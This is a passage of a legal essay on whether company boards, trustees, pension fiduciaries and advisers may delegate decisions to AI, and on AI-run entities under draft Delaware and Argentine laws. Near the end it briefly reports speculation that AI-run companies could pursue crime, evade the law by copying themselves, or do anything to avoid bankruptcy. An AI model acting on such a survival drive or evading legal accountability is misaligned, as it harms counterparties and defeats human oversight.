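The Trans Union ruling alarmed directors and their insurers. Delaware's legislature responded with section 102(b)(7), which *Cooking Caremark?* traces partly to a perceived crisis in the market for directors' insurance. The section allows exculpation clauses, which a company can put in its certificate of incorporation to free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Companies typically include one, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Authorizes 102(b)(7) Exculpation of Senior Officers* (2022). Under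 the text quoted in Potter Anderson's *What Litigators Need to Know About the Amendments to Section 102(b)(7)*, no clause can excuse disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law, unlawful dividends or improper personal benefits.

Since 2022 the clause can also protect senior officers, but not against claims brought by the company or on its behalf. A chief executive who pressed the board to approve an AI's memo might therefore have to compensate the company, even though the directors who voted for it would not.

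Directors can still face consequences for breaching the duty of care. National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)* notes that a court can issue an injunction, and shareholders can vote careless directors out. But an injunction can stop a merger only if shareholders learn how the board decided before the deal closes. For most Delaware directors, serious financial risk begins with bad faith, such as knowingly making no attempt to do their job. A board that merely reads an AI's memo badly has little to fear from a claim for damages.

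### Britain and Australia

Section 173 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires a director to "exercise independent judgment". A director may follow advice, so long as the decision to follow it is her own. A director who properly reviews an AI's proposal and then agrees with it would probably comply, even without redoing the analysis. The section makes exceptions for agreements the company has properly entered into and for anything its constitution authorises. A British company could therefore try to write an AI's role into its constitution, but its directors would still owe a duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence under section 174. Section 232 voids any provision that exempts them from liability for negligence, so Britain has no equivalent of Delaware's exculpation clause.

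The leading English case on delegation, *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), followed the collapse of Barings Bank. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had reported large profits from supposedly low-risk trading while hiding losses that reached £827 million. The court disqualified three of the bank's directors. It held that directors may delegate and may trust their staff to a reasonable extent, but must keep supervising and must understand the business well enough to do so. A board that lets an AI trade or set prices would therefore need to know enough about the system to recognise implausibly good results.

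Australia's best-known case is *ASIC v Healey* (2011), brought by the country's corporate regulator. The directors of the Centro property group approved accounts that classified about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on managers and auditors, but the Federal Court held that they had to read the accounts themselves and apply what they already knew about the company's debts. The court rejected the excuse that they had too much to read, because a board can control how much information it receives. The non-executive directors received no fine or ban.

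Directors made the same excuse in *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), about the casino company Star Entertainment, and this time the judge discussed AI. According to Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance*, the directors argued that nobody could expect them to review hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when some papers arrived only minutes beforehand. Justice Lee criticised the argument. He accepted that directors could use AI to summarise their papers, but LSJ's *When duty calls* quotes him as saying that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment".

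His remarks on AI did not decide the case, and the non-executive directors won. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that they were entitled to rely on the chief executive and the general counsel to report serious risks, but neither did. Some of the relevant facts were in appendices to the board papers. An AI summary might have brought those facts to the directors' attention or omitted them, and the judgment does not settle who would be responsible for an omission.

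### A chatbot's takeover plan

No court appears to have decided whether directors may rely on an AI's report when they approve a transaction. The closest Delaware case is *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (Will, 2026), which was about a contract. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million in 2021 and promised up to $250 million more if revenue was high enough. The contract gave the studio's leaders operational control and let Krafton dismiss them only for cause.

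When forecasts showed that a new game would trigger the extra payment, Krafton's chief executive asked a chatbot for a "takeover" strategy. Krafton then locked the studio out of its publishing platform and dismissed three of its leaders. The judge found that "Krafton followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations" (quoted in eDiscovery Today, *ChatGPT's Recommendations Key in Defendant's Strategy to Take Over Plaintiff Company*, 2026). She held that the company had breached the contract, and she reinstated the studio's chief executive.

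Tom's Hardware's *South Korean company following ChatGPT management advice forced to backtrack by court* links the ruling to a principle that directors and officers must exercise independent human judgment. The ruling did not depend on that principle, since Krafton would have broken the same contract if a human consultant had written the plan. The case may matter more as an example of how a company's reliance on AI can be proved. Board minutes rarely show how much of a decision came from an AI, but a stored conversation can show what an executive asked for and how much of the answer the company carried out.

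### One merger, three boards

Suppose a Delaware company that makes hospital beds receives a cash offer of $41 a share. An AI system with access to the company's accounts writes a thirty-page memo that values the shares at $37 to $43 and recommends accepting.

In the first version, the directors meet for two hours, hear a summary, ask no questions and vote in favour. This is formal approval, and it passes the first Delaware test because the board voted and could have refused. Whether the directors met their duty of care depends on what they had read. If they had studied a sound memo beforehand, they knew more than Trans Union's board did, and a court might not find gross negligence. If they only heard the summary, their case looks much like *Van Gorkom*. Section 141(e) would help only if a human officer or expert had presented the memo. With the usual exculpation clause, the directors would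 owe no damages unless a court found bad faith. British directors who did this would probably breach sections 173 and 174.

In the second version, the directors get the memo a week early. They ask the finance chief to rerun the figures with slower growth, and learn that the AI left out a large hospital contract the company expects to win. They hire a bank to value the company separately, discuss whether to sell, and go back to the bidder, who raises the offer to $43. This is at least informed review, and considering whether to sell brings it close to independent judgment. It meets the Delaware duties and should meet the British and Australian ones too. That would still be true if a rival's shares doubled the following year and made the sale look like a mistake.

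The third board resolved a year earlier to accept any offer above $35 that the system recommended. When the memo arrives, an officer signs the merger agreement without a further vote. The minimum price does not make the delegation valid, since the boards in *Clarke* and *Field* had set limits too. *Clarke* also weakens the defense that the directors were free to repeal the resolution, because that case also concerned a board resolution and the court still found an invalid delegation.

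Delaware also requires the board itself to approve a merger agreement, and section 141(c)(2) bars it from delegating that approval even to a committee of directors. Directors may sign a consent that takes effect on a future event, but the event must occur within 60 days, and any director can withdraw consent before it takes effect. Holding a meeting to vote as the resolution demands would supply the missing vote, but directors who believed they had no choice would still not be exercising their own judgment.

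The third board's directors might also have to pay damages. In the *Walt Disney* litigation, the Delaware Supreme Court held in 2006 that a director who intentionally disregards a known duty acts in bad faith, and an exculpation clause does not protect directors from damages for bad faith. Directors who knew that they had to evaluate each offer and arranged never to do so could face that claim. In Britain, they would breach their duty of care, and also their duty of independent judgment unless the company's constitution authorised the arrangement.

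### Could directors have to use AI?

Some scholars think the law may eventually count against directors who don't consult an AI. Floris Mertens of Ghent University argued in 2023 that directors' existing obligation to inform themselves before deciding could become a "duty to rely on the output of AI", according to Board Agenda. He limited this mostly to decisions based on data analysis, where software may outperform people. Delaware law gives the argument some support, because its duty of care already requires directors to consider all material information reasonably available to them. A flaw in a target company's accounts becomes reasonably available if an AI can find it in an hour for a few dollars.

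Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, discussed the literature on such a duty in a May 2026 lecture, *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026). He expects familiarity with how a company uses AI to become an increasingly important part of a director's duty of care. In a 2025 survey of 638 American directors that he cites, 35% said their boards had incorporated AI into their oversight work. As long as most boards do without AI, a shareholder would find it hard to prove that a board was grossly negligent for not using it, and exculpation would usually prevent damages anyway. The duty seems more likely to develop first in Britain or Australia, where ordinary carelessness can be a breach.

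Mertens's phrase "rely on the output" also goes further than his argument supports. Directors' need for information can justify requiring them to consult an AI, but not requiring them to follow its advice. A duty to follow it would conflict with the cases on abdication. Even a duty to consult could put pressure on directors to follow the advice. A director who rejected it and turned out to be wrong would have to explain why they disregarded a written warning in the company's files, while one who followed it could cite it in their defence.

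## May trustees, pension managers and advisers hand decisions to software?

Trustees may delegate investment decisions to an outside firm, and the firm may let software make them. A trustee can let the firm buy and sell a trust's shares without asking first, and may be safer for doing so, whereas Delaware directors may not commit in advance to following someone else's decision on a core matter. Trust law used to ban such delegation, but the ban was abandoned because it harmed beneficiaries. The current rules assume that whoever receives the power can owe duties and be sued, and software can't do either.

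### How the ban fell

The classic American statement of the ban on delegation is in the Restatement (Second) of Trusts (1959), the American Law Institute's summary of trust law, which courts often follow. Section 171 barred trustees from delegating acts they could "reasonably be required personally to perform", and a comment on the section included choosing investments among those acts.

Langbein (1994), in *Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law*, found one good purpose for the rule against delegation by trustees. A trustee needs a court's permission to resign, and a trustee who could delegate the whole trust would in effect be appointing a successor without that permission. Langbein found the other purposes weaker. The person who set up the trust might have wanted that particular trustee's judgment, but hardly anyone cares that much about who picks the shares. The rule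 was also supposed to stop beneficiaries from paying twice for the same work.

In practice, the rule often meant paying twice. Trustees could hire investment advisers as long as they judged the advice for themselves, so many hired an adviser and then routinely approved whatever the adviser recommended. This kind of formal approval predates concerns about AI by decades. When an investment went wrong, the lawsuit depended on whether the trustee had exercised independent judgment. Langbein thought it more useful to ask whether the trustee had chosen, instructed and monitored the adviser with care. He was not neutral, since he was drafting the uniform law that would make this the test.

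Trusts once mostly held land that the family lived on, which took little expertise to look after, but by the late twentieth century they typically held stocks and bonds. Good lawyers wrote permission to delegate into the trusts they drafted, so the ban on delegation mainly affected people with bad lawyers or none. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts reversed the ban in 1992, in a rule that is now section 80. Trustees must still act personally, except where a prudent person might delegate, and a trustee who imprudently fails to delegate can be in breach of duty.

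The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model statute of 1994, turned this into legislation. More than 45 American jurisdictions had adopted it by 2023, according to Greenleaf Trust's *Trustee's Duty to Delegate*. Section 9 (enacted in Colorado as Colorado Revised Statutes, *Delegation of investment and management functions*) requires a trustee who delegates to use reasonable care, skill and caution in selecting the agent, setting the scope and terms of the delegation, and periodically reviewing what the agent does. A trustee who does this is not liable for the agent's decisions. Under the old law, a Washington court held in 1927 that a trustee who delegated became a guarantor, responsible for any loss whether or not the delegation had caused it.

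Section 807 of the Uniform Trust Code applies the same three conditions to a trustee's "duties and powers" generally, as in the West Virginia Legislature's *Delegation by trustee*. Some states have kept more of the old duty not to delegate. California's *CA Prob Code Section 16012* keeps it for everything except investment and management, and the Louisiana Legislature's *Delegating performance* still bans delegation, with exceptions.

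In England and Wales, Part IV of the Trustee Act 2000 lets trustees authorise "any person" to act as their agent. If the agent will manage investments, the trustees must first write a policy statement on how to manage them, and the agent must agree in writing to comply with it. The trustees must then keep the arrangement under review and step in if necessary. Trustees of private trusts may not use this power to delegate decisions about who receives the trust's money.

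### An agent that nobody can sue

All these texts treat the agent as a person. New Hampshire Statutes' *Delegation by Trustee to an Agent* (2026) makes this explicit by allowing delegation "to any person". Under section 9 the agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care and, by accepting the job, submits to the state's courts, neither of which software can do. Under Kansas Legislature's *Delegation of investment and management functions* (2024), a trustee must also look into the agent's experience, past performance, professional licensing and insurance against mistakes. An AI system might have an excellent record, but it will have no licence or insurance.

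Trustees can use AI despite the poor fit, but their liability depends heavily on whether they hire a firm that runs the AI or run it themselves. Suppose a retired teacher is the trustee of $2 million for her nephews, and she hires an investment firm, as her agent, whose AI chooses and trades the shares. If she picked the firm carefully, agreed sensible terms and reads its reports, she is not liable when the AI loses a fifth of the money. The trust can claim against the firm if the firm was careless.

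Now suppose the trustee subscribes to an AI system and connects it to the trust's brokerage account. She has no agent, so the AI's trades are legally her own. She isn't automatically liable for losses, because liability depends on her conduct, not on how the investments turned out. But she loses the protection that section 9 gives trustees who delegate, and she would have to show that running the system as she did was prudent for someone with her knowledge.

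A court could instead hold that she did give away the power to choose investments, and that the exception for prudent delegation doesn't help her because it covers only delegation to an agent. She would then be in breach even before the AI lost any money. That reading seems strained if she checks the trades and can stop them, but more plausible if she left the system running unsupervised for a year. No court appears to have settled the point.

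A trustee might argue that the AI's developer is her agent. The developer would probably disagree, since it agreed to supply software, not to invest a trust's money. Its standard terms may also limit its liability for what customers do with the output. Such limits create another problem, because the official comment on section 9 warns that a trustee can't prudently sign an agreement that leaves the trust without recourse against reckless mismanagement. The English Act forbids terms that restrict an agent's liability unless they are reasonably necessary.

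Hiring a firm also creates a risk for beneficiaries, who bear any loss the firm causes if the trustee was careful and the firm has no money. A trustee choosing between two firms with equally good software therefore has reason to ask which could pay a judgment.

### Pension plans

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private-sector pension plans in the United States. Those who make decisions for a plan must act prudently and for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor's Proposed Regulation on Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains. The standard of prudence is that of someone "familiar with such matters", so ignorance of investing doesn't excuse an employer, which needs to learn or hire someone with that knowledge.

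ERISA lets a plan delegate control of its assets to an "investment manager". The plan's trustees are then generally not liable for what the manager does, although Langbein notes that federal courts have held trustees liable for choosing or monitoring a manager badly. Under section 3(38), an investment manager must have the power to manage, buy or sell plan assets, and must be a registered investment adviser, a bank or an insurance company. It must also acknowledge in writing that it is a fiduciary.

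An AI system can't be an investment manager because it can't register as an adviser or acknowledge a duty. A registered firm can be one even if it leaves every trade to an AI, because the definition limits who may take responsibility for the money but doesn't require a human to make the investment decisions.

A company can also become an ERISA fiduciary without being appointed, by exercising discretion over a plan's assets. In April 2026, the Labor Department issued guidance on when this rule applies to proxy advisory firms, which recommend how investors should vote their shares (Mayer Brown's *DOL Issues New Guidance Targeting Retirement Plan Proxy Voting* (2026)). By the same logic, a vendor whose AI decides what a pension plan buys could be a fiduciary even if its contract calls it a software supplier. Most plans use AI in ways that are less likely to make the vendor a fiduciary. *Harnessing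 AI Under ERISA* (Ostrower and Lazzarotti, 2025) treats AI largely as something that plan fiduciaries buy from vendors, whom they must select and monitor.

The law is looser when software only gives advice. According to Miller Canfield's *Back to the Future* (2026), the Labor Department has reinstated its 1975 five-part test. Under that test, an adviser is a fiduciary only if it regularly gives individualised investment advice for a fee, on the mutual understanding that the advice will be a primary basis for decisions. A chatbot that advises a worker just once to move her retirement savings into an annuity probably fails the "regularly" part, in which case its provider would owe her no duty under ERISA. A broader 2024 definition would have covered advisers who help savers make such moves, but two federal courts blocked it (ThinkAdvisor, 2026).

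### Automated advisers

An automated adviser, or robo-adviser, asks clients about their age, income and tolerance for risk, then uses software to build and adjust a portfolio for each of them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment advisers, confirmed in 2019 that these firms owe their clients the same fiduciary duty as any other registered adviser. The firm owes that duty even if no human reviews any of the trades. Since a 2024 amendment, a firm may register with the SEC as an "internet adviser" only if it advises all of its clients exclusively through a website or app whose software generates the advice.

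The duty of care therefore applies to how the firm builds and monitors its system. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke advises that the duty extends to understanding, testing and monitoring AI tools, and that AI has not "as yet" changed advisers' obligations. Proskauer expects SEC examiners to ask about much the same things. In January 2025, before the current wave of guidance, the hedge fund manager Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties to settle SEC charges that it had known about weaknesses in its trading models for years before fixing them. The charges did not depend on whether a human had approved each trade.

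Many advisory firms may not be meeting even this standard. Randall (2026), in *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask*, reports that many rushed to use AI without first checking the tools, although the article promotes one vendor's list of questions for checking them.

Proxy voting raises the question of how much human judgment the duty requires. Large investment managers vote at thousands of company meetings a year, and many have followed a proxy adviser's recommendations by default unless somebody overrides them. In January 2026 JPMorgan Chase planned to replace such advisers with its own AI platform, Proxy IQ, which would analyse more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers (Mayer Brown (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*). The change would also leave the bank without an outside firm that might share the blame for a bad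 vote.

Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, praised this use of AI the day after the *Journal*'s report, speaking for himself and not the Commission. He argued that AI agents could read hundreds of proxy statements and recommend votes almost for free, provided that advisers train them and review their output, so that AI "enhances—not replaces—human judgment". But in the same speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026), he complained about how much effort it takes to override a default, and asked whether clients benefit from an adviser's expertise when its votes nearly always match a proxy firm's. An in-house AI raises the same problem. It can apply the adviser's own voting policy instead of a standard one, but a portfolio manager with several hundred recommendations to review has little more reason to question them than if they came from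 a proxy firm.

According to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026), Daly has also acknowledged that regulators have not yet decided when an AI tool is itself giving investment advice, when it needs to register, or who is responsible for its output.

### How far the precedent reaches

The history of trust law gives some support to people who want the law to let AI make more decisions. The law stopped insisting on trustees' personal judgment once delegating served beneficiaries better, and if AI comes to invest more reliably than human managers, a trustee who refuses to use it could be in breach. The history is also a reason to doubt that rules against delegation will keep humans in charge. The ban on delegating investments was mostly a default that a well-drafted trust document could override, and where it did apply, trustees often complied only in form.

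Lawmakers who allowed trustees to delegate decisions made the trustee answerable for choosing and supervising the delegate, and the delegate answerable for its own work. When a trustee runs an AI alone, no delegate is answerable for the AI's work. Legislatures could fill this gap by making developers liable or requiring insurance, but so far the usual solution is to put a registered firm between the client and the software.

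The change was also narrower than it looks. Trustees still can't delegate an entire trust, which was the one thing Langbein thought the old rule was right to forbid. Investment is also unusually easy to delegate, because beneficiaries mostly want the same thing from it and can judge the results from the accounts. A trust might instead let its trustee decide which grandchildren to help, when one wants to go to medical school and another has a failing restaurant. The English Act keeps that decision with the trustees unless the trust's terms allow otherwise. The Uniform Trust Code doesn't list decisions that trustees must make themselves, so an American court would have to ask whether a prudent trustee would delegate this one. The grandparent may well have chosen the trustee for knowing the family, and it is hard to say what record of past performance would show that an AI was better at making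 the decision.

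## Can a company exist with no human making its decisions?

An AI can already make nearly all of a company's everyday decisions if humans own the company and allow it. One American scholar argues that existing statutes also permit a company with no human behind it, but this is disputed, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. Delaware and Argentina are each considering a law for companies run by AI. Under both drafts, someone other than the AI would be responsible for some of the company's obligations.

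### Companies without members

The owners of an LLC, called members, govern it through an operating agreement, a contract that can replace most of the statute's default rules. Shawn Bayern (2014), a law professor at Florida State University, suggested using that freedom to put software in control of a company.

Suppose a programmer has written software that rents out online storage, sets its own prices and orders its own servers. She forms an LLC with herself as the only member, then signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever the software determines. Next she transfers the software and some money to the company. Finally she withdraws, under a clause that lets the company carry on with no members.

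The software still isn't a legal person, but the company is, and the company's governing document ties it to the software. Through the company, the software can own property, make contracts and go to court, as Bayern explained in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019). He reasoned in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any observable state of an algorithm. A contract can make a payment depend on a program's output, just as it can make one depend on tomorrow's temperature.

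The last step of Bayern's method is the weakest. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a template that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. The method works only if the operating agreement can override that rule. Bayern has some support for this, because the template lists the rules that an agreement can't change and this one isn't on the list. But the template also defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is awkward to argue that the agreement can still govern a company with no members.

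Critics have also objected more broadly that courts would block such companies because the idea is too far outside legal experience, because judges would fear a robot takeover, or because law exists to promote human rights. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, rejects all three arguments. He may be right, but a judge who disliked the result could still block such a company by treating the 90-day rule as mandatory.

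In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepted that the method works and found it alarming. He argued that companies with no human controllers "greatly exacerbate the threat" from AI, and that they would do best in crime and other antisocial business because there would be nobody to arrest. A company also gives software an identity to trade under, and the people it deals with may not realise that no human is in charge. Such a company would have trouble with banks, which usually want to identify the people behind an account. But LoPucki pointed out that online businesses were already taking payment in digital currencies and hiring humans for offline tasks.

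The memberless LLC removes more human functions than any other arrangement discussed here. Nobody owns it, manages it or can amend its agreement. A court could still dissolve it, and its creator could be liable for building it carelessly, but creditors could rely only on the company's own assets.

In 2021, Wyoming passed the best-known American law on companies run by software. It lets an LLC register as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), whose members typically hold digital tokens and vote with them. Some of a DAO's rules are written as smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions automatically on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. As first enacted, the law allowed a DAO to be "algorithmically managed" if its smart contracts could be updated. Several states now recognise businesses governed through blockchain software (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware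 wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Most smart contracts, though, execute fixed instructions, such as paying out a share of income each month, so they replace the people who carry out decisions more than the members who vote on them.

### A shop run by an AI

Much of what these schemes are meant to achieve needs no special law. Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna decides what to stock, what to charge and whom to hire. Quinn reports that Luna also posts monthly updates on the shop's blog.

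Luna doesn't need to be a legal person to run the shop. The business that owns a shop like this is legally the seller, tenant and employer, and American law generally treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it. When Luna orders candles, the business owes the supplier. If the business is a corporation, it needs human directors, who keep their usual duties. An LLC needs only an owner, and a sole owner who lets software run her firm has no co-owners who could object that she neglected her oversight.

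Outsiders can still sue her. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, as Markovic (2026) notes in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. So an arrangement like Andon Market's can remove humans from ordinary management, but they remain as owners, potential defendants and the people who can switch the agent off. Under existing law, the owners can't be sure that a court will treat the agent's mistakes as the company's alone.

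### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create a new kind of entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Its manager would have to be an AI agent, meaning software that makes autonomous decisions towards predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The draft would let software hold that post by widening "person" to include an AI agent wherever the word refers to the manager. Supporters of a President AI try to get the same result from California's existing definition of "person".

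The AI would manage the business and act as the company's agent, so its contracts would bind the company. The draft would require the AI to document every action it took in a signed record, but not its reasons. However, companies in the trial would also have to keep all the business records they produced until at least two years after leaving it.

Each AIC would have exactly one member, either a human or a Delaware corporation, partnership, trust or LLC. The member chooses the AI, can replace it, and can dissolve the company at any time. If the AIC loses its AI manager, for example because a supplier withdraws the model, the member has 30 days to designate another and must run the business in the meantime. Most company law treats human management as normal, but an AIC would use it only until a new AI takes over. A court may dissolve an AIC that has had no AI agent for 30 days.

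An AIC with no member also dissolves, and its operating agreement can't provide otherwise, which rules out the last step of Bayern's method. One AIC can't be the member of another. But the draft doesn't guarantee that a human makes the member's decisions, because the member may be an ordinary LLC, and an AI could do most of that LLC's work. The member may name a "member representative", who must be human, but the draft doesn't require that person to examine what the AI does.

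The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but the draft places no such duties on the AI. The member's duties may be hard to enforce because only the member can sue in the AIC's name, so unless the company had changed hands, the member would have to sue itself. Because of the same rule, an AI agent could at most defend a lawsuit under the June text, although the bill's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that agents could do almost anything in business, even file lawsuits.

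### What an AI knows and intends

Many legal claims depend on somebody's state of mind. To win a fraud claim, for example, the victim generally has to show that the seller knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was. It is hard to say what a state of mind means for software, so section 81-103 of the draft presumes that the AI and the AIC know any fact the AI "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the AI intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent human could reasonably have foreseen.

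Suppose an AIC sells a used forklift to a builder and describes it as safe. The maker had recalled that model two years earlier, and the recall notice was in the agent's training data. The AIC would be presumed to have known about the recall unless it could rebut that presumption, so the builder wouldn't have to prove that the agent retrieved the notice when it wrote the advertisement.

The words "can derive" could cover a great deal. A capable model might be able to work out from public accounts that a customer was close to bankruptcy, and the draft would presume that it knew this even if it had never looked. Human managers don't face so strict a rule. But the presumption applies to the AI and the AIC, not to the member, so it makes the company easier to sue without making its owner any more responsible. In criminal cases, the US Constitution limits how far a state can presume intent.

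### A 30-month trial

At first, AICs would exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies can ask for exemptions from particular rules. The programme would last 30 months, and each company would have 24 months to finish its test. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court would choose the participants. It could exempt a participant from a state rule only if the agency responsible for that rule agreed. Applicants would have to swear that they could shut the AI down.

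Only Delaware entities could apply, and an AIC could test its business only with other entities, not individuals. Andon Market therefore couldn't sell to passers-by as an AIC, though it could perhaps supply offices. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC would have to disclose who its member was, that Delaware did not endorse it, and when the test would end. The Secretary of State, or a designee, could suspend the test and order the company dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe it was breaking the law or harming the state's residents.

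### Who pays for two million dollars of fish

The draft begins with the usual protection for owners of an LLC, that only the company is liable for the company's debts. It then adds a more generous one. If the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when the AI acted, nobody can hold the member liable solely because the AIC was the member's instrument or agent.

To have adequate capital, the AIC must meet five conditions. It must be able to continue in business, have enough capital for the kind of business it does, and pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to it. The draft leaves the Secretary of State to set the minimum.

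Suppose the minimum is $250,000. A food distributor forms an AIC to run a cold store for wholesalers. The AIC has no debts and $900,000 in assets, including $300,000 in cash. To save electricity, its AI agent lets the temperature rise overnight, which ruins $2 million worth of a wholesaler's fish. A court orders the AIC to pay the wholesaler that amount.

If the AIC was adequately capitalized that night, the wholesaler can collect $900,000 from it but can't recover the remaining $1.1 million by arguing that the AIC was merely the distributor's tool. The draft doesn't explain how much capital is "sufficient", so the wholesaler might argue instead that $900,000 was never enough for a business that held $2 million worth of other people's fish.

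Now suppose the distributor had withdrawn $200,000 the month before. The AIC has only $100,000 in cash when the fish spoil, so it fails the test and the extra protection disappears. The distributor isn't automatically liable, but the wholesaler can now try to prove that the AIC was the distributor's instrument or agent. If the wholesaler succeeds, the distributor may have to cover the $1.3 million that the AIC can't pay. If the distributor knew that the withdrawal broke the rules, it must also return $150,000 to the AIC, since it could lawfully have taken only $50,000.

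Even full capital doesn't protect a member who used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or who allowed business outside the company's stated purpose when it knew or should have known. The draft counts a violation as willful if the violator "should have known" that the law prohibited the conduct, which is closer to carelessness than to deliberate lawbreaking. Because members can read all of the AIC's records, they would struggle to plead ignorance of a pattern that the records made obvious. Members therefore have some reason to supervise the AI, but mainly to check that it obeys the law and keeps to the company's purpose, rather than to judge the quality of its decisions.

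### Is the shield too strong or too weak?

Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection. The draft gives at least one reason for doubt, because it requires a member to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized" and lets the AIC's creditors enforce that obligation. After the fish spoil, the AIC owes $2 million and needs assets of more than $2.25 million to pass the test. Read literally, the draft would make the distributor contribute at least $1.35 million, which is enough to pay the wholesaler in full.

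That reading would leave the liability shield with little effect, and it is hard to reconcile with another section, under which the member isn't liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". But that section protects members only from liability that arises "solely" from being a member, so a court could hold that the duty to add capital is a separate obligation. The drafters could settle this by adding a sentence, but until they do, a cautious investor would have to treat the shield as unreliable. The owner could also be liable for its own carelessness, such as choosing an agent it knew to be faulty, because the draft preserves liability for a member's own conduct.

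Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, makes the opposite objection. He told the *Financial Times* that the shield seemed too generous and lacked a developed justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The two criticisms are compatible because they depend on different readings of the same text. If the duty to add capital ends once the AI has caused a loss, Baker has the stronger argument, because an owner could keep years of profits and lose only what was in the company at the time. Ordinary companies already offer similar protection, but no statute requires courts to ignore how completely their owners controlled them.

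In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that businesses will deploy autonomous agents whatever the law provides, so the state should give those agents a legal form that makes their conduct visible and gives injured parties someone to sue. The argument for visibility is reasonable, but it supports registration, record-keeping and capital requirements more than a liability shield. Injured customers of Andon Market already have someone to sue.

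The authors have a stake in the framework. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. The Next Web criticised that overlap in *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Patibanda-Sanchez has also said that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", about a third of which come from company taxes and fees.

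The public would also see less than the talk of visibility suggests. Quinn points out that many records submitted to state regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The public register would show the company's name, member, purpose and registered agent, and a statement that an AI runs it. The description of the AI's abilities and training would be in the operating agreement, which the company doesn't have to file. The committee would have to publish a final report, but could wait up to six months after the last test ended. The draft also bars participants from appealing the committee's decisions to a court.

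Quinn described the bill as still a draft on 19 November 2026, and nobody had introduced it in the legislature by then. According to Markovic, it has cleared a legislative subcommittee, and Spotlight Delaware expects lawmakers to take it up in 2027. It would need a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax. On 26 October, James Comer, the Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan and warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on such state projects.

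### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government has sent its Congress a bill that goes further than Delaware's by making human shareholders optional. It would create a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots could run. President Javier Milei presented this as a company that needs nobody in charge, but *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies two humans in its most autonomous version, which resembles a DAO.

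The first is a legal representative, who binds the company whenever an act requires a person's signature. As Stanciuc describes the role, it looks like purely formal approval, since the representative is there to provide a signature the law requires, not to exercise judgment. The second is a promoter, who sets the company up and has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. The promoter could therefore risk more than a Delaware member, who might lose only the capital. But this liability appears to be limited to the company's formation, so a supplier left unpaid three years later may have no claim against the promoter. Delaware's duty to keep the company funded, by contrast, lasts as long as the company does.

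Delaware's bill would therefore still require a human owner with money at stake and the power to replace the AI. Argentina's might not require owners, but it would still require someone to sign and someone to answer for the company's initial obligations. As reported, neither bill requires these people to supervise the AI afterwards.

The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari as arguing that bankruptcy would be equivalent to death for a company with no human making its decisions, so the company would presumably "be willing to do anything to avoid that fate". Whether an AI would value its company's survival depends on the goals its makers give it, but a system rewarded for long-run profit would have an incentive to avoid bankruptcy, since a bankrupt company earns nothing.

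The bill was still in a Senate committee in August 2026. On 11 August, Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* that the governing party had revived the debate there despite criticism. At a hearing the following week, specialists in company law disagreed about the bill, and one asked the Senate to reject it, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). Most of the objections the newspaper reported were not about AI. The bill would rewrite Argentine company law as a whole, and officials from two provinces complained that it would take over provincial powers. The AI provisions could therefore pass or fail for reasons unrelated to their merits.

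### Companies that copy themselves

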